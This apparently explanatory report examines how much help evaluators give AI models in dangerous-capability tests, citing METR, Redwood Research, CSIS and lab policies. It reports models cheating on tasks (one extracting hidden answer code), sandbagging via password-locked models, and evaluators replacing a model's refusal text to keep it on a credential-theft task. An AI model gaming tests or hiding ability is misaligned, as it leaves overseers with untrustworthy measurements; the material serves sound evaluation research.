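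METR acknowledged that it had not tested its categories of failure and had never carried out a full evaluation by this method. It suggested checking the result by having a second team try to raise the score, or by applying the procedure to a model trained to act less capable unless it sees a password. If the procedure works, it should bring out the hidden ability without the password.

### Scaffolds tuned on the test tasks

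Help can also reach a model through its scaffold. If evaluators improve this software while watching the model fail a task, they may fit it to that task even without writing a hint. METR faced this problem in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which tested four agents on 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help.

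The researchers had developed their scaffolds on tasks that partly overlapped with the final test, and acknowledged that this might have inflated the scores. They thought a large effect was unlikely because most of their changes fixed bugs or added general advice, and because the agents seemed, from informal observation, to do about as well on new tasks as on the ones used in development. Neither argument covered the web browser. They had improved the browser on four particular tasks, and one of these, listing the BBC's most-read articles, was also in the test.

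Even so, only one of the four agents completed the BBC task, and the four together completed 9 of their 48 runs. Any inflation therefore doesn't change the main conclusion, because agents that fail with favourable software are unlikely to do better without it. The inflation would matter more to someone who cited one of the nine successes as evidence of skill.

Kinniment and colleagues also warned that their results set no upper limit on the risk from a model, because someone could build a better scaffold or train the model further. The scores could therefore understate what the models might eventually do, even if they overstate how well those agents would do on similar tasks.

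The human overseers also helped when a model refused a task. They replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with one saying that it would make a plan, then let the model continue. They did this ten times in one run, in which the agent tried to obtain the login details of a student who had agreed to take part. The replacement contained nothing about the task, so the run still measured the model's own ability to plan the attack, though not its willingness to carry it out.

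### METR's practice in 2026

METR now keeps its development and test tasks separate. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough computing budget and whether it cheated to get any of its scores. The result is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

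This measure allows few hints, because the human experts whose times define each task's length generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. If METR gave a plan only to the model, a human time of eight hours would no longer reflect the difficulty of the task the model was given.

METR also tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds limit models' performance by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models (METR, 2026). Neither agent clearly outperformed METR's scaffolds. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamplings with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The comparison covers two models on mostly software tasks, so it does not contradict the large differences between scaffolds that Starace found on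 GAIA.

An outside evaluator can't rule out under-elicitation on its own. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks that it hadn't seriously underestimated the model's capabilities relied on OpenAI's assurances, including that METR hadn't missed any useful tools or elicitation techniques.

In June 2026, METR had more trouble with undeserved successes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its simplest scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

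| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A model that finds the answer in the test environment has received unintended help. Counting the run as a success overstates the model's ability to do the task, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The cheating may also be evidence of skill at breaking into systems. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged the model not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

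### Two purposes of elicitation

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes that evaluators often combine. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to set an upper limit on what people could get from a model by prompting it, training it further or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to set an upper limit on what the model itself might do in deployment, where some input could trigger dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing.

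When the concern is human attackers, a team of testers stands in for them, and the team's result is an upper limit if the testers have more labour and skill than the attackers. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than terrorists who act alone, but not more than the whole open-source community. Testers can then give the model any help those terrorists could. They may give more, since they want an upper limit, but the more they add, the less useful the limit is for judging the real danger.

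When the concern is the model's own behaviour in deployment, there may be no attacker to give hints, so the relevant help is the information the model will come across in its work. A company's AI agent might read a message that mentions the memo in the archive task, and a test without that message would understate what the agent could do. Hints are also a poor remedy for deliberate underperformance, because the model could ignore them.

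### What the attacker already has

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, compares an attacker's expertise, money, materials and access to rungs on a ladder, and the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible to a gate. A government, a criminal group and a novice start with different resources, and a model can provide only some of what each lacks. It can explain how to enrich uranium, for example, but can't supply the centrifuges.

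On this account, a test that starts from a prepared state is fair for a well-equipped laboratory that has already completed the early steps, but would overstate what a novice could achieve. Musheno recommends tests that compare how novices, experts, organisations and governments perform with and without a model, and argues that evaluators should record which human interventions and physical constraints remain.

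The ladder represents expertise less well, because expertise affects every step. An expert asks better questions and notices wrong answers, which many novices in the laboratory trial did not do. Attackers can also plan harmful work themselves and divide it among separate requests. To represent a skilled attacker, an evaluator may therefore need an expert to work with the model throughout, because a fixed set of finished steps would leave out much of what the attacker contributes.

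### What the rules require

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety rules for developers of the most advanced models in the European Union. Developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

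The Future of Life Institute summarises the code as requiring "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These must match what potential misusers could do, suit the model's expected use, and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Examples include more computing time per answer, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, all of which can work across many tasks. A task-specific hint is harder to justify under the matching requirement unless a misuser could plausibly come up with it.

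State-of-the-art methods may also exceed what a novice could manage. To find out what novices can do, a developer would then need a second set of runs with ordinary prompts and tools.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI, treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the same principle from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company still uses. The principle does not apply to successes with solver code.

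OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Generous help is useful for ruling out a capability, because a model that fails with a detailed plan is unlikely to succeed without one. However, results from OpenAI's cyber ranges suggest that this reassurance may not hold for the next model. A pass with help leaves open whether the model could succeed without it. OpenAI makes a similar point about its automated tests, some of which can help rule out a capability but can't establish one.

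Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets no specific elicitation standard in its main sections. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier version had a separate section on capability assessment, with a preliminary and a comprehensive stage. The current policy instead requires Anthropic to report its evaluation results and explain its reasoning about the risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review some of these reports. This approach lets evaluators adapt the help they give to the threat, but gives outsiders no fixed standard for judging whether the help was enough.

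Both companies define their thresholds partly by who uses the model. The last column of this table is an inference from those definitions:

| Threshold | Who works with the model | Help that would overstate the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: known biological or chemical threats | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Advice from a specialist |
| OpenAI: highest level of cyber capability | Nobody, after someone sets a high-level goal | Any plan or hint |
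| Anthropic: new biological or chemical weapons | A well-funded team that may include recent PhDs | Advice from a world-leading specialist |

In the last row, Anthropic wants to know whether a model can replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. Someone with a recent PhD could therefore help the model during the test. If a leading specialist wrote the hints, they would supply the expertise the test is meant to measure in the model.

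### What each error costs

Evaluators who give too little help may declare a dangerous model safe, and the developer may then release it without safeguards. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't recall them when someone finds a better prompt. Too much help may lead the developer to delay a useful model or pay for safeguards against a threat that doesn't exist.

Excessive help can also hide what limits the model. Musheno argues that safeguards should target the particular barrier that AI is weakening. An evaluator who supplies the hardest step can't tell whether the model could do it unaided, so the developer may direct safeguards at the wrong barrier.

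How much help evaluators should give depends on the consequences of giving too much or too little. For example, suppose evaluators test 200 combinations of a model and a dangerous task, and a real attacker could use the model to complete the task in 20 of them.

| Type of test | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 10 of 20 | 9 of 180 |
| With hints | 1 of 20 | 90 of 180 |

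The hints prevent nine misses and cause 81 extra false alarms, so they are worthwhile if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely if the missed capability could cause a pandemic, but it is less clear if it could only cause a minor fraud.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. In the evaluation protocol accompanying its guidelines, METR recommends that developers often respond to a worrying result by pausing and building better tests, "rather than taking expensive action to mitigate risks that might not be present". If an alarm leads only to a few weeks of further testing, evaluators can reasonably give more help in the first test.

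Even a little help can change the outcome when a score is near a threshold. METR's protocol groups tasks into levels, each with tasks about four times as long as those in the level below. The evaluator adds up the success rates at all the levels to get a total $L$, and converts it into a time horizon in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}.$$

METR thought that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. If $L$ is 2.9, the horizon is 56 minutes. A hint that increases the success rate at one level by ten percentage points raises $L$ to 3.0 and the horizon to 64 minutes, so the developer can no longer rely on METR's judgement.

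METR's alternative to such hints is to measure the model with general elicitation and then adjust the score for what further training or several more months of elicitation might add. This keeps the measurement separate from the guess about future improvement, whereas a hinted score mixes the two. But METR had only rough estimates of how large the adjustment should be.

A developer that builds better tests after an alarm could also choose tests that its model will fail. METR warned that companies might face intense pressure to do this and wanted independent experts to examine any new tests and their results.
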